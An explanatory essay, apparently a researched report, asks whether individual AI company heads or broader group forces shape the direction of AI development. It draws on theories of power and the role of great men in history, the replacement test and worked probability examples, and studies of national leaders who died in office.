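# Individuals or institutions: who holds power over the direction of AI development

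## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The direction of AI development consists of many choices about which AI systems developers build, what safeguards they add, when they release the systems and who may use them. People who study these choices disagree about whose behaviour to examine. Some take an individual approach, explaining or predicting the course of AI from the abilities, beliefs and choices of a few identified people, mostly company heads and leading researchers. Others take a group approach, working from the past behaviour of large sets of actors, such as firms, states, investors or professions. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who wants safer AI might try to persuade five executives or might try to change the law and the incentives that any executive would face.

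In *How to think about the AI gods* (2026), an article for the news site Axios, Jim VandeHei takes the individual approach, explaining Anthropic by Dario Amodei's motives, OpenAI by Sam Altman's and Google DeepMind by Demis Hassabis's. Amodei used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he must build a dangerous technology before reckless people do. He describes Altman as a gifted salesman with an unshakable belief that AI systems will keep improving as they get larger. Hassabis doubted this, and he expected scientists and world leaders to oversee the work and delay showing it to the public.

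VandeHei says he distilled this from the journalist Kevin Roose's book "The AGI Chronicles" and from Roose's interviews and podcast appearances. According to CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), the book is about how the world arrived at its present worries about AI. The publisher's description on NetGalley lists new reporting on the quarrels that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI and on Altman's firing and reinstatement. The article therefore summarizes a reporter's interpretation of what three men think, and it is most useful as an account of what they say they want. VandeHei presents Hassabis as a scientist forced into a race he did not want, on a path he doubted. If that is right, competition did more to set DeepMind's course than its founder's beliefs did, which counts against the article's focus on individuals.

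An analyst who takes the group approach asks how governments and firms responded to earlier dangerous technologies and expects them to behave much the same way again. Berger (2026), in *Who should hold the keys?*, looked at American atomic law. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission a monopoly over atomic research, and in 1954 it rewrote the law to open the field to private industry.

The weak point here is the choice of past cases, or reference class, because an analyst who starts from the atomic bomb will expect early state control, while one who starts from electricity probably won't. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity. Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, uses a much wider class that includes all the transformative technologies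 that have troubled politicians and regulators.

### Some terms from AI

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each lead a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. In training, software adjusts the weights of a large network, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, until the network's outputs improve. Training needs computing power, or compute, which means both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write. That cost keeps the number of frontier developers small.

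The term also has a legal meaning. According to National Law Review's summary of California's law SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the computation used in later modifications of a model counts towards the total. The looser meaning is more useful for asking who has power, because a fixed threshold will eventually include models that are no longer near the frontier.

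An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights hold what the model has learned, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publishing them lets other people reuse, modify or adapt the model. The developer cannot recall them afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. The decision to publish weights is a good test case for questions about power because somebody makes it on a particular day and no successor can undo it.

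### Power, and power over what

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

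*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by Robert Dahl, defines power in a way that can be measured. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In one of Dahl's examples, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, even though they do as he says, because they would have kept right anyway. Dahl measures the amount of power as the chance that B responds if A acts, minus the chance that B responds if A does not. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

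A company head who wants to build ever larger models, at a time when investors will fund little else, is in a similar position to the man on the corner. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the proposal that some people get what they want without trying and are best described as lucky. The company head may be lucky in this sense. The match between his wishes and the outcome is not, on its own, evidence that he caused it.

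Dahl's measure makes sense only for a specified response, and power over one issue may not predict power over another very well. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their apparent influence on roll-call votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Only three senators were in the high group on both, and Senator Byrd was high on taxes and the economy but low on foreign policy.

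For AI, the most important distinction is between direction and pace, meaning how fast the field as a whole advances. A team that finds a better training method in March, when another team would have found it in August, has changed the pace. A company that sells a finished model only to customers it has vetted has changed the direction. The release date of a finished system is also a matter of direction, because somebody chose it, whereas the date of a discovery is a matter of pace.

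Talent also differs from authority, so evidence that someone is exceptionally able does not show that anyone has to obey them. Weber used "authority" only for relations of command, where a given group of people will probably obey an order with a given content. He did not include influence that comes from skill in discussion, or a big bank's ability to force other banks into a cartel. A brilliant researcher may invent the method a model depends on and still have no say in whether the company publishes the weights, while an executive with no technical gift may be able to decide that. A supplier can shape both their plans without commanding either. Nvidia is an example, with 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Talent can still win a person authority, as Altman's gift for selling did if VandeHei is right about it.

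Authority may belong to a person or to a position. Under what Weber called legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they trust that person's exceptional qualities, and they tend to stop if the leader fails for long. When leaders leave, their successors inherit the power of the office but not the personal power. Weber did not expect either type to be pure in practice, and the founder of an AI company will usually have some of each. Stead and Hobbs point out that company heads have also had to keep the support of boards and senior executives, but think that loyal AI systems could weaken this dependence.

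Companies are hard to place when sorting explanations into individual and group ones. A company is a group of people who argue, block each other and strike bargains, but it can also act as a unit, signing contracts and releasing products. Dahl allowed for both views, since his actors could be individuals, offices, groups, governments or whole states. He also warned that looking at a company from outside can mislead. In his example, the president of an imaginary XYZ Corporation announces new policies and his top officials comply at once, but every policy first came to him from the head of the sales department.

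The two approaches can therefore describe the same event without contradiction. VandeHei credits Altman's salesmanship for the enormous sums OpenAI has raised. An analyst who focuses on groups would begin with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies across the industry are putting into AI infrastructure. That explains why the money was available, while VandeHei's account might explain why so much of it went to one firm. The two accounts conflict only over what would have happened if someone else had been in charge.

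### The replacement test

The replacement test makes that comparison. Gautam Mukunda, a leadership scholar quoted in Big Think's *Can We Measure Presidents Like Baseball Players?*, measures a leader's impact as the gap between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader. Baseball statisticians similarly count the games a team wins above what it would win with a substitute in place of a given player. Big Think gives the example of Jack Welch, the celebrated head of General Electric. The company was good at picking managers, so another head would probably have done very well too, and Welch's own impact may have been much smaller than his success suggests.

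Usually more than one replacement is possible, and a more general version weights each by its probability:

influence = Y(person) − [p₁ × Y(replacement 1) + p₂ × Y(replacement 2) + …]

Here Y is the outcome, such as a date or the probability of a decision, and the weights p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one.

Two invented examples show how the calculation works. In the first, a researcher finds a cheaper way to train models, and a rival team would have found the same method five months later. Her influence on the date is five months. Her influence on direction is zero if the rival would have published on the same terms and no important choice depended on those five months. If the rival would have kept the method secret, her influence on direction is no longer zero.

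In the second, the head of a frontier developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a new model. He would do so with probability 0.8, and his likely successor with probability 0.3. His influence on the choice is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is large for a decision that nobody can reverse. The 0.3 may be an average over possible successors. Suppose the board has a 0.6 probability of appointing a cautious candidate, who would publish with probability 0.1, and a 0.4 probability of appointing a bolder one, who would publish with probability 0.6. The average is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. Mukunda's version uses only the most likely alternative, here the cautious candidate, and gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

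The arithmetic resembles Dahl's, but the baseline is different. Dahl compares an actor who acts with the same actor doing nothing, while the replacement test compares the actor with a successor. If staff always publish when the head gives the order and never otherwise, the head's power in Dahl's sense is 1. If the successor would have given the same order with the same probability, the replacement test yields zero, although the office is just as powerful. The test therefore measures personal influence, and a low score is no evidence that the post is weak.

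The second term is the hard one, because nobody observes it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted this kind of reasoning for people choosing jobs, and later partly took it back. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons for caution: the job may stay empty, the next-best candidate may be much worse, and whoever would have taken the job is now free to work elsewhere, with effects of their own. The formula can account for the first two by including an empty job and a bad successor among the possible replacements. The third is harder to account for in AI, because people who leave a company may stay in the industry and found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

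### Where evidence could come from

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the formula. Theory can identify the conditions under which a person would be irreplaceable. Studies of leaders who died in office come closest to showing the second term, because chance removed the leader and a real successor took over. Research on scientists who died or lost their posts works in a similar way. Records of AI research show how often separate teams reached the same result and how far apart in time, like the five-month gap in the first example. Historical comparison across many governments and firms gives a rough estimate of what a typical replacement would do. Case studies can establish in detail who decided and what they wanted, but their writers must usually rely on their own judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Surveys and indices mostly record reputation. Forecasts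 and simulations are for situations with no track record, such as a company whose head no longer needs most of the staff.

These sources can disagree even when none is wrong. A person may matter a great deal to a release decision and hardly at all to the pace of research, so studies of the two will reach opposite conclusions. Averages can also hide exceptions. Interviewed in *The making of a stellar president* (Koch, 2012), Mukunda said that social scientists had powerful arguments that leaders hardly matter, that historians had irrefutable examples of leaders who did, such as Napoleon, and that the two sides were speaking past each other. Both can be right if most leaders resemble their likely replacements and a few do not.

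A measure of power can mistake correct guesses for influence. Dahl had no record of what senators did before a vote, so he used the votes themselves. He recognized that a senator who guessed which way the majority would go, and voted with it, would look like one of the most influential people in the chamber. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a company head who announces whatever the market was about to demand would wrongly appear powerful.

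## Theory: when one person can change an outcome

Historians and philosophers were arguing about the influence of individuals long before AI existed. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle took the boldest position in his 1840 lectures on heroes. "The History of the world is but the Biography of great men," he said, and his great men included prophets and poets as well as rulers. He thought the genius of a few people was decisive, though he did not deny that everyone else had some effect on events.

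The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that crediting social change to great men explains nothing until somebody explains the great men. Unless their origin is supernatural, he reasoned, they are products of their ancestry, language, institutions and inherited knowledge, like everybody else. "Before he can remake his society, his society must make him," Spencer wrote. He concluded that to understand the changes a great man begins, one should study the conditions that produced both the man and the changes.

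Leo Tolstoy went further in *War and Peace* and denied that leaders direct events at all. Kellerman's *Great Men* repeats a summary of his view by Daniel Immerwahr, a reviewer for The New Yorker. On this view, people who credit Napoleon with making history make the same mistake as someone who watches cattle walk past and assumes that the front cow is leading the herd.

Spencer's argument has a gap, because a cause is still a cause if it has causes of its own. A company head whose upbringing made him cautious may still delay a product that another head would have shipped. Spencer also needed to show that the same society would have supplied a replacement who did the same things. Tolstoy's view is easier to check, at least in principle, because it implies that the herd would carry on if the front cow turned aside.

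Kellerman, a leadership scholar, thinks that leaders, followers and context all matter. Few people would disagree, but this view doesn't help predict when the outcome will depend on a leader.

### James on forks in history

The philosopher and psychologist William James, in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), answered Spencer with a story about a boy who kills a sparrow with a stone. The bird's death depended on remote conditions, since the boy would have been somewhere else that day if Europe's early history had been different. But someone who studied the early Celts in order to find and punish the culprit would let the boy escape. James thought that people look for causes with a purpose in mind, and that Spencer's conditions were too remote to serve any.

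James's main argument came from Darwin, who held that variations arise from causes inside the organism and that the environment then preserves some and destroys others. Tall trees kept long-necked giraffes alive, but they did not also produce the long neck by making the animal stretch, as earlier naturalists had supposed. James said the same of unusual people. Society does not produce Shakespeare's peculiar mind, and if Shakespeare had died as a baby, no other mother in Stratford would have had to bear a duplicate. Society adopts or rejects the people who turn up. If John Stuart Mill had been born in the tenth century, he would have died unknown. But once a society adopts someone, that person changes it, and the changed society will welcome different people afterwards.

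James also accused Spencer's follower Grant Allen, who thought geography explained the differences between nations, of confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Breaking eggs is necessary for making an omelette but does not guarantee one. Borneo and New Guinea have much the same climate but very different animals. Similarly, cheap computing power may be necessary for a certain kind of AI product without determining which of several products appears.

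According to James, a student of society can predict only that if a certain sort of person shows the way, society will follow. A historian might have foreseen that Germany and Italy would unite if somebody started the process, but nobody could have foreseen that each would unite under one dominant state instead of as a federation, because that depended on Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III holding power at the same time.

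His weakest example is Sardinia. He asked why the island had stagnated while Sicily flourished, and answered that nobody with enough patriotism and ability had been born there. His only evidence was the stagnation itself, though he criticised Allen for explaining each nation's character after the fact. Writers on AI can make the same mistake when they call a founder a visionary because his company won, or say the market was ready because the product sold.

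### Plekhanov on what individuals cannot change

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, writing in 1898, accepted that individuals affect events, but only to a limited extent. He gave the example of the Prince de Soubise, an incompetent French general who kept his command in the Seven Years' War because Madame de Pompadour, the king's mistress, protected him. France lost its best colonies in that war, and Plekhanov agreed that it might have had a different future under a king with a different attitude to women. But he argued that the same weakness in the king's cook would have had no historical importance. The king's weakness mattered only because French society gave enormous influence to whoever was king and had no means of overruling him.

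He then considered whether others would have replaced particular leaders had they died early. He argued that if a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, somebody else would have taken his place, and his party would still have lost power, perhaps some months earlier or later. If a bullet had killed Napoleon in Italy, France had the best soldiers in Europe, so other generals would still have won the wars, though less brilliantly. The middle class wanted a strong man to restore order, and politicians had already mentioned Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte for the role. Plekhanov concluded that influential people can change individual features of events and some of their consequences but not the general trend.

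He also explained why this is hard to see. Once Napoleon became military ruler, no other general could take that position, so nobody saw what the others could have done. Observers then credit Napoleon with the whole force of the movement that brought him to power, which Plekhanov called an optical illusion. The leading company in a new market may create a similar illusion, since investors and customers who have chosen it are no longer available to its rivals. The illusion is a good reason to distrust impressions of greatness, but it does not show that the hidden substitutes were any good, which Plekhanov had to assume.

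In *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, Shaw (1988) finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory but his discussion of individual action more insightful. That discussion is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a feature of events rather than part of the general trend. Plekhanov conceded that a more peaceful general in Napoleon's place might not have roused all Europe against him, in which case the Bourbon kings would not have returned to France. If the Napoleonic Wars count as a feature, the theory is nearly impossible to refute and leaves a great deal to individuals. The arrival of capable language models may be part of a general trend, but the safeguards on them and the rules about who may use them look like features. Someone could therefore accept Plekhanov's theory and still expect a few people to have a large effect on the direction of AI development.

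James and Plekhanov agree more than their reputations suggest, since both thought that large changes were coming and that particular people determined how they happened. They disagree about how long one person's influence lasts. James thought that each path a society takes rules out some later possibilities and that the effects of its past persist, whereas Plekhanov thought that unmet social needs keep pushing events back towards the same course.

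In AI, the effect of one person's decision can fade or last. Suppose a company head's decision raises the share of users who have a certain safeguard by 10 percentage points over what it would have been under another head. If competition halves that difference every year, only 1.25 points remain after three years. If rivals copy the safeguard and regulators require it, the difference may last or grow. Publishing a model's weights is closer to James's bent tree, because nobody can take them back.

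### Hook on finding a fork and making one

In *The Hero in History* (1943), Sidney Hook, an American philosopher who admired James, used the idea of forks to distinguish two kinds of influential people. New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook* explains his view that when a society is at a crossroads, the choice of path may depend on one individual. Hook called a person "eventful" if history would have gone differently without his act. An "event-making" person changes history through outstanding intelligence, will or character, and he helps create the fork as well as choosing a branch.

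A review of Hook's book in The Spectator (1945) used the emperor Constantine as an example of an eventful man. His conversion to Christianity had great consequences, but the reviewer thought he lacked the moral stature and vision of a hero. Hook's main example of an event-making man was Lenin. Hook thought the October Revolution would not have happened without him.

The distinction matters for the replacement test because the result depends on when the imagined replacement takes over. A successor who replaces a founder the day before a product launch faces the same decision with the same product, staff and money. If the successor takes over seven years earlier, there may be no product to launch. A test that starts just before the decision will usually capture the effect of an eventful person but miss much of what an event-making person did. Starting earlier is fairer to founders but requires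 much more guesswork.

A person can also be eventful through incompetence. ACOUP's *Gap Week* (2026), a post on a history blog, argues against Carlyle that very incompetent leaders have often shaped history. It recommends Kiran Pfitzner's essay on Kaiser Wilhelm II as a case study. But a leader's incompetence matters only if he has control, and historians dispute whether the Kaiser did. John Röhl holds that Wilhelm controlled every fundamental decision on appointments, foreign policy and armaments up to 1914. Christopher Clark questions this in *How powerful was the Kaiser* (London Review of Books).

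Soubise is a clearer example, since he did hold a command and many other officers would have done better with it. A reckless head of an AI company could be highly influential in the same way if every likely successor would have been careful. So importance is not evidence of talent, and a list of the most gifted people in AI may be a poor guide to whose departure would change the most.

### Greenstein's two questions

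In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) turned the old dispute into questions that an analyst can ask about a particular decision. He asked whether the act was necessary for the outcome (action dispensability) and whether another person in the same position would have acted differently (actor dispensability). He explained in a note that, strictly speaking, actor dispensability concerns the person's characteristics. For rough work, he recommended imagining how the other available people would have behaved in comparable circumstances, which is the simplest form of the replacement test.

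A person's characteristics explain an outcome only if the act made a difference to it and a replacement might not have performed the act. If the act has the same effect whoever performs it, the two parts multiply:

influence on the outcome = (p − q) × (a − b)

Here p is the probability that the person acts and q the probability that the replacement does. The outcome has probability a if somebody performs the act and b if nobody does. In the earlier invented example, the company head would publish a model's weights with probability 0.8 and his successor would do so with probability 0.3. In this example, criminals will also obtain a capability with probability 0.9 if the company publishes, and with probability 0.5 if it doesn't, because other developers may publish something similar. The head's influence on whether criminals obtain it is then (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. If rivals were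 certain to publish, b would rise to 0.9 and the head's influence would be zero, no matter how much his views differed from his successor's.

Greenstein argued that a person's act matters only if the environment is open to restructuring, the person holds a position from which to restructure it, and the person's strengths and weaknesses suit the task. He warned that an analyst cannot prove an environment was open to change merely by pointing out that somebody changed it. James made this error about Sardinia. Greenstein added that skilful people, such as Hook's event-making person, can alter their environment over time, so a study that treats conditions at one moment as fixed will underestimate them.

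Greenstein's conditions for different people to act differently are more numerous:

- The situation is ambiguous, because it is new, complicated or contradictory.
- The people facing it have no shared habits of thought to guide them and cannot simply take their cue from others.
- No serious penalty attaches to the alternatives, or somebody has feelings strong enough to ignore the penalty.
- The act demands initiative or effort beyond what the role conventionally requires.
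- The act is spontaneous.
- The outcome in question is the manner of an act, such as its style or persistence, instead of whether it happens at all.

He also borrowed from Robert Lane and David Sears's work on public opinion. People's characters show more when an issue is vague or remote, when the debate is abstract, and when the consequences of acting are hard to assess. Early decisions about advanced AI fit that description well.

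Urgency does not necessarily give individuals more influence over an outcome. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, leaders are interchangeable both in routine business and when "the room is on fire", a phrase from the scholar Robert Jervis, because then everyone runs. Leaders differ in the many situations between these extremes, where several courses of action look reasonable.

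Byman and Pollack reported in *International Security* in 2001 that many political scientists thought individuals differed too much to support any generalisation. They responded by generalising about the conditions under which leaders matter. They proposed that leaders matter more when power is concentrated in one person's hands, when institutions are in conflict and when circumstances are changing fast.

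### Applying the questions to a release

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of its language models, on 30 November 2022. Whether the release was necessary depends on the outcome in question. The public would probably have had access to a capable chatbot by the mid-2020s without it, since Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. The release mattered much more to the timing of the race for chatbot users, which began that winter.

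OpenAI was in a position to change the outcome because it had a working model and needed no government's permission to release it. Its chief executive had less freedom than the company, since the board could dismiss him, as it briefly did in 2023. Skill probably mattered more in the years of hiring and fundraising before the release than in the decision to release the model.

Several of Greenstein's conditions suggest that another head of OpenAI might have chosen differently. The industry had no settled standard for when such a system was ready, no American law penalised an early release, and nobody could tell how the public would respond. But OpenAI had sold access to its GPT-3 model since 2020, so releasing models was becoming routine, and its staff could take cues from competitors. Under these conditions, who led the company could have considerably affected when and how the system was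 released, but had little bearing on whether people would ever get chatbots. The conditions don't show who made the decision or what that person's likely replacements wanted.

### Different questions about the same event

Some of the disagreement between the two approaches disappears once each side states its question fully. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), used a story in which a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery stores. A "why" question usually contains an unspoken "instead of what", and two people who fill it in differently can both be right.

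OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and not a year later partly because of what its managers believed and feared that autumn. Different managers might have waited. The falling cost of computation does little to explain this timing, since it would have permitted a release in either year. But explaining why language models became commercial products in the early 2020s and not ten years before requires cheaper computation, investors with a great deal of money, and the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most of this second explanation would still hold if one company had had different managers.

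In general, a factor explains a contrast only if it differs between the two alternatives. Explanations based on individuals therefore work best when the alternatives are close together, such as two launch dates or two sets of terms for the same model, while those based on groups work best for comparing whole decades or industries.

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, 1992) explains why a general explanation can be informative even to someone who already has the detailed one. When water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks, the detailed explanation names the particular molecules whose impact broke the glass. The general explanation is that the water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecules or other would break it. This covers many ways the crack could have happened, and it tells us that the flask would have cracked even if those particular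 molecules had been elsewhere. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack.

James had used the example of a warship to make a related point. A scientist can study the mould on a biscuit in the storeroom without knowing the ship's nationality, and a captain in the middle of a battle should ignore the biscuit.

Explaining commercial AI by money and computing power works like the explanation by temperature. If one laboratory had held back, these conditions made it likely that another would have sold something similar. But the comparison with the flask holds only to the extent that other developers could have taken that laboratory's place. There are only a few frontier developers, and they differ from one another, whereas the flask contains an enormous number of nearly identical molecules.

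### Methodological individualism

The individual approach is easy to confuse with methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of social events should ultimately refer to what individual people do and believe. Weber held a version of this doctrine, as do many economists. It does not imply that any single person is important. An economist may explain the price of bread by the choices of millions of shoppers, none of whom could move the price alone. Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even when each household has only a mild preference about its neighbours. His model consists entirely of individuals, but replacing any one of them would barely change the result. Hegel, by contrast, gave great men a central place in history, but only as agents of what he called the World Spirit.

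Philosophers still disagree about whether social structures cause anything. *Social Causation* discusses Rom Harré's view that only people can make or transform social reality, and replies that people could not cause anything either if they had no structures to act within. An analyst of AI can take either side. Even if individual people ultimately make every decision at Google, their successors might decide the same way.

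### When averages predict

How well a group's past behaviour predicts its future depends partly on how many independent decisions go into the result, and this can be worked out. Suppose that an outcome is a weighted average of several actors' choices, such as the average strictness of safeguards across all AI use. Each actor's weight w is its share of power over the outcome, and the weights add up to one. Each choice is uncertain to the same degree, which we can measure by its variance σ², the average squared distance from the expected value. If the actors choose independently, then

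variance of the outcome = σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

With a thousand equal actors, the squared shares add up to 0.001. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of a surprise, falls to about 3 per cent of what it is with one actor. Unusual choices in one direction cancel unusual choices in the other, so an analyst who knows the average tendency can predict the outcome well without knowing anything about individual actors.

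Now suppose there are five developers, with shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.32. The effective number of actors is one divided by this sum, or about 3.1. The five unequal developers therefore produce as much uncertainty as about three equal ones would, and the typical surprise is still 57 per cent of what it would be with a single actor. The largest developer has half the power but contributes 0.25 of the 0.32, or 78 per cent of the variance. Someone with time to study only one company in detail should therefore study the largest.

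The idea comes from economics. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), Xavier Gabaix pointed out that shocks to individual firms can move a whole economy if some of those firms are large enough. Many economists had assumed that such shocks cancel out. In an economy of a million equal firms, they nearly would. If each firm's output typically varied by 12 per cent from year to year, independent shocks would move the total by only about 0.012 per cent. But real economies contain a few very large firms, and Gabaix estimated that shocks particular to the 100 largest American firms accounted for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

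If the actors' choices are not independent, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the sum of squares S becomes S + ρ(1 − S). For the five developers, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.66, and the effective number of actors drops from 3.1 to about 1.5. Adding more developers no longer solves the problem, because the shared part of their behaviour never averages out.

Whether this hurts the group approach depends on why the developers' choices move together. If all five respond to the same investors or the same new law, an analyst who observes that common cause can predict all of them. If four of them copy the largest, the analyst needs to know how that one company makes decisions, and perhaps how one person there thinks. Suppose that for every unit by which the largest developer loosens its safeguards, the others loosen theirs by 0.6. Its total effect on the average is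 then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, well above its share of 0.5. If the others instead tighten theirs by 0.6 to attract worried customers, its effect shrinks to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Some outcomes depend on whether any one company acts, not on the average of all five companies' choices. If one publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the other four cannot undo that by being cautious. Suppose each company would publish with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least one publishes is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If a bolder head takes over one company and raises its probability to 0.5, the combined probability rises to about 0.67, regardless of the company's size.

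## Studies of leaders: deaths in office and comparisons between tenures

A leader effect is the part of the variation in an outcome that is due to who was in charge. It is hard to measure by comparing how countries or companies did under different leaders, because results also affect who stays in charge. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, studied national leaders from 1951 to 2014 and found that a change of leader was half a percentage point more likely in a year when growth was one percentage point lower. If slumps end tenures, growth can seem to depend on the leader even when leaders have no influence on it. The feedback is much stronger in American professional football. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, calculated that a season one standard deviation better than usual cuts a coach's risk of losing his job by 13 percentage points, from an average of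 24%.

Luck can also look like skill, especially over a short period. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season of any coach in the league's history. His second season was mediocre, and he never coached professionally again. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which every coach was equally good, and in 62% of them at least one coach had a first season as good as Walsh's.

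National economies are noisy too. Suppose that the true differences between leaders have a standard deviation of 1.5 points of growth a year, and that growth also varies by 5 points from year to year for other reasons. Over a four-year term the good and bad years partly cancel, but the noise in the average is still 5/√4 = 2.5 points, which is more than the difference between leaders. The best estimate of a leader's contribution is then only a fraction of what the record shows:

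1.5² / (1.5² + 2.5²) = 0.26

When a country grows four percentage points faster than usual under a leader, the leader deserves credit for about one of those points. Lasting differences between countries make a leader's contribution even harder to estimate. When Easterly and Pennings included these differences in a simulation, an extra point of average growth under a leader corresponded to only 0.18 of a point of true contribution. Assuming that all leaders were identical would have produced smaller errors than relying on the growth records.

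### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office, because economic growth can affect how long leaders stay in power but has little to do with the timing of a heart attack. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 who were assassinated, because trouble in the country may have motivated the killers. Of the remaining 77, who died of natural causes or in accidents, 57 had usable growth data from before and after their deaths.

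Economic growth changed sharply after some leaders died. Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party communist state in Mozambique, died in a plane crash in 1986. Growth averaged −7.7% a year under him and 2.4% a year afterwards, when his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels. But many other deaths had no visible effect, and growth often changes sharply in countries where no leader has died.

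The statistical test allows for this. For each death, Jones and Olken took average growth over the five years after it and subtracted average growth over the five years before, leaving out the year of the death itself. They squared the difference, since they had no view on whether the dead leader was better or worse than the next one, and divided by the squared difference that ordinary fluctuations would produce. The statistic J is the average of these ratios:

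J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)]

Here σ is the typical yearly fluctuation in growth and T is the number of years on each side. With σ at 6 points and T at 5, the denominator is 14.4 and its square root is 3.8. So if leaders had no effect, growth would still typically shift by almost four points from one five-year period to the next, and J should be about 1.

Jones and Olken got 1.31. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the excess over 1 gives the size of the leader effect:

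(leader effect)² = (J − 1) × σ²/T = 0.312 × 36/5 = 2.25

The square root is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year (Jones and Olken's own figure is 1.47). After a decade, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would have been under an average leader.

The evidence for this is fairly good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a J this large would occur about 6% of the time. In a second test, which ranked the change at each death against changes in other years in the same country, the probability was 2%. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if every leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, as expected.

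The shock of a sudden death could also change growth, whoever took over. Jones and Olken found that growth hardly changed on average after these deaths. When they skipped two more years after each death, J stayed at 1.31, but the ranking test was no longer significant. Berry and Fowler cite later work by Besley and colleagues in which growth was 0.2 percentage points a year lower after an unexpected change of leader, so the estimate may include some effect of the disruption.

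The result most relevant to AI is that leaders affected growth more where they faced fewer constraints. For the 29 autocrats in the sample, J was 1.62, which implies a leader effect of 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. For the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Among autocracies, growth changed unusually after a leader's death only in countries without political parties, though that group contains just nine deaths. The effect was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature. Jones and Olken thought their results fitted Weber's view that individuals matter when institutions do not constrain them. But the poorest countries showed no leader effect, perhaps because a very weak state cannot carry out its ruler's decisions.

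A J of 1 does not show that democratic leaders are powerless, because the test compares each leader with the successor who actually took over. If ρ is the correlation between successive leaders, the full formula is

(leader effect)² = (J − 1) × σ² / [T × (1 − ρ)]

When a governing party replaces a dead prime minister with a colleague who has the same programme, the correlation ρ between the two leaders is close to 1, and growth will change little however much power the office carries. The main estimate also depends on ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the same J of 1.31 would imply a leader effect of 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

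If a study finds no effect because successors resemble the leaders they replace, that result is still the right answer for the replacement test, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what would happen if an outsider took over.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

Fifty-seven deaths are not many, and few companies or cities have had enough leaders die in office for a similar study. Berry and Fowler designed a test that can use every tenure. They first calculate r-squared, the proportion of the variation in the outcome that is explained by differences between the leaders' averages. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country or company, keeping the length of each tenure the same, and calculate it again. If leaders matter, r-squared should be higher for the true order than for most of the shuffled ones.

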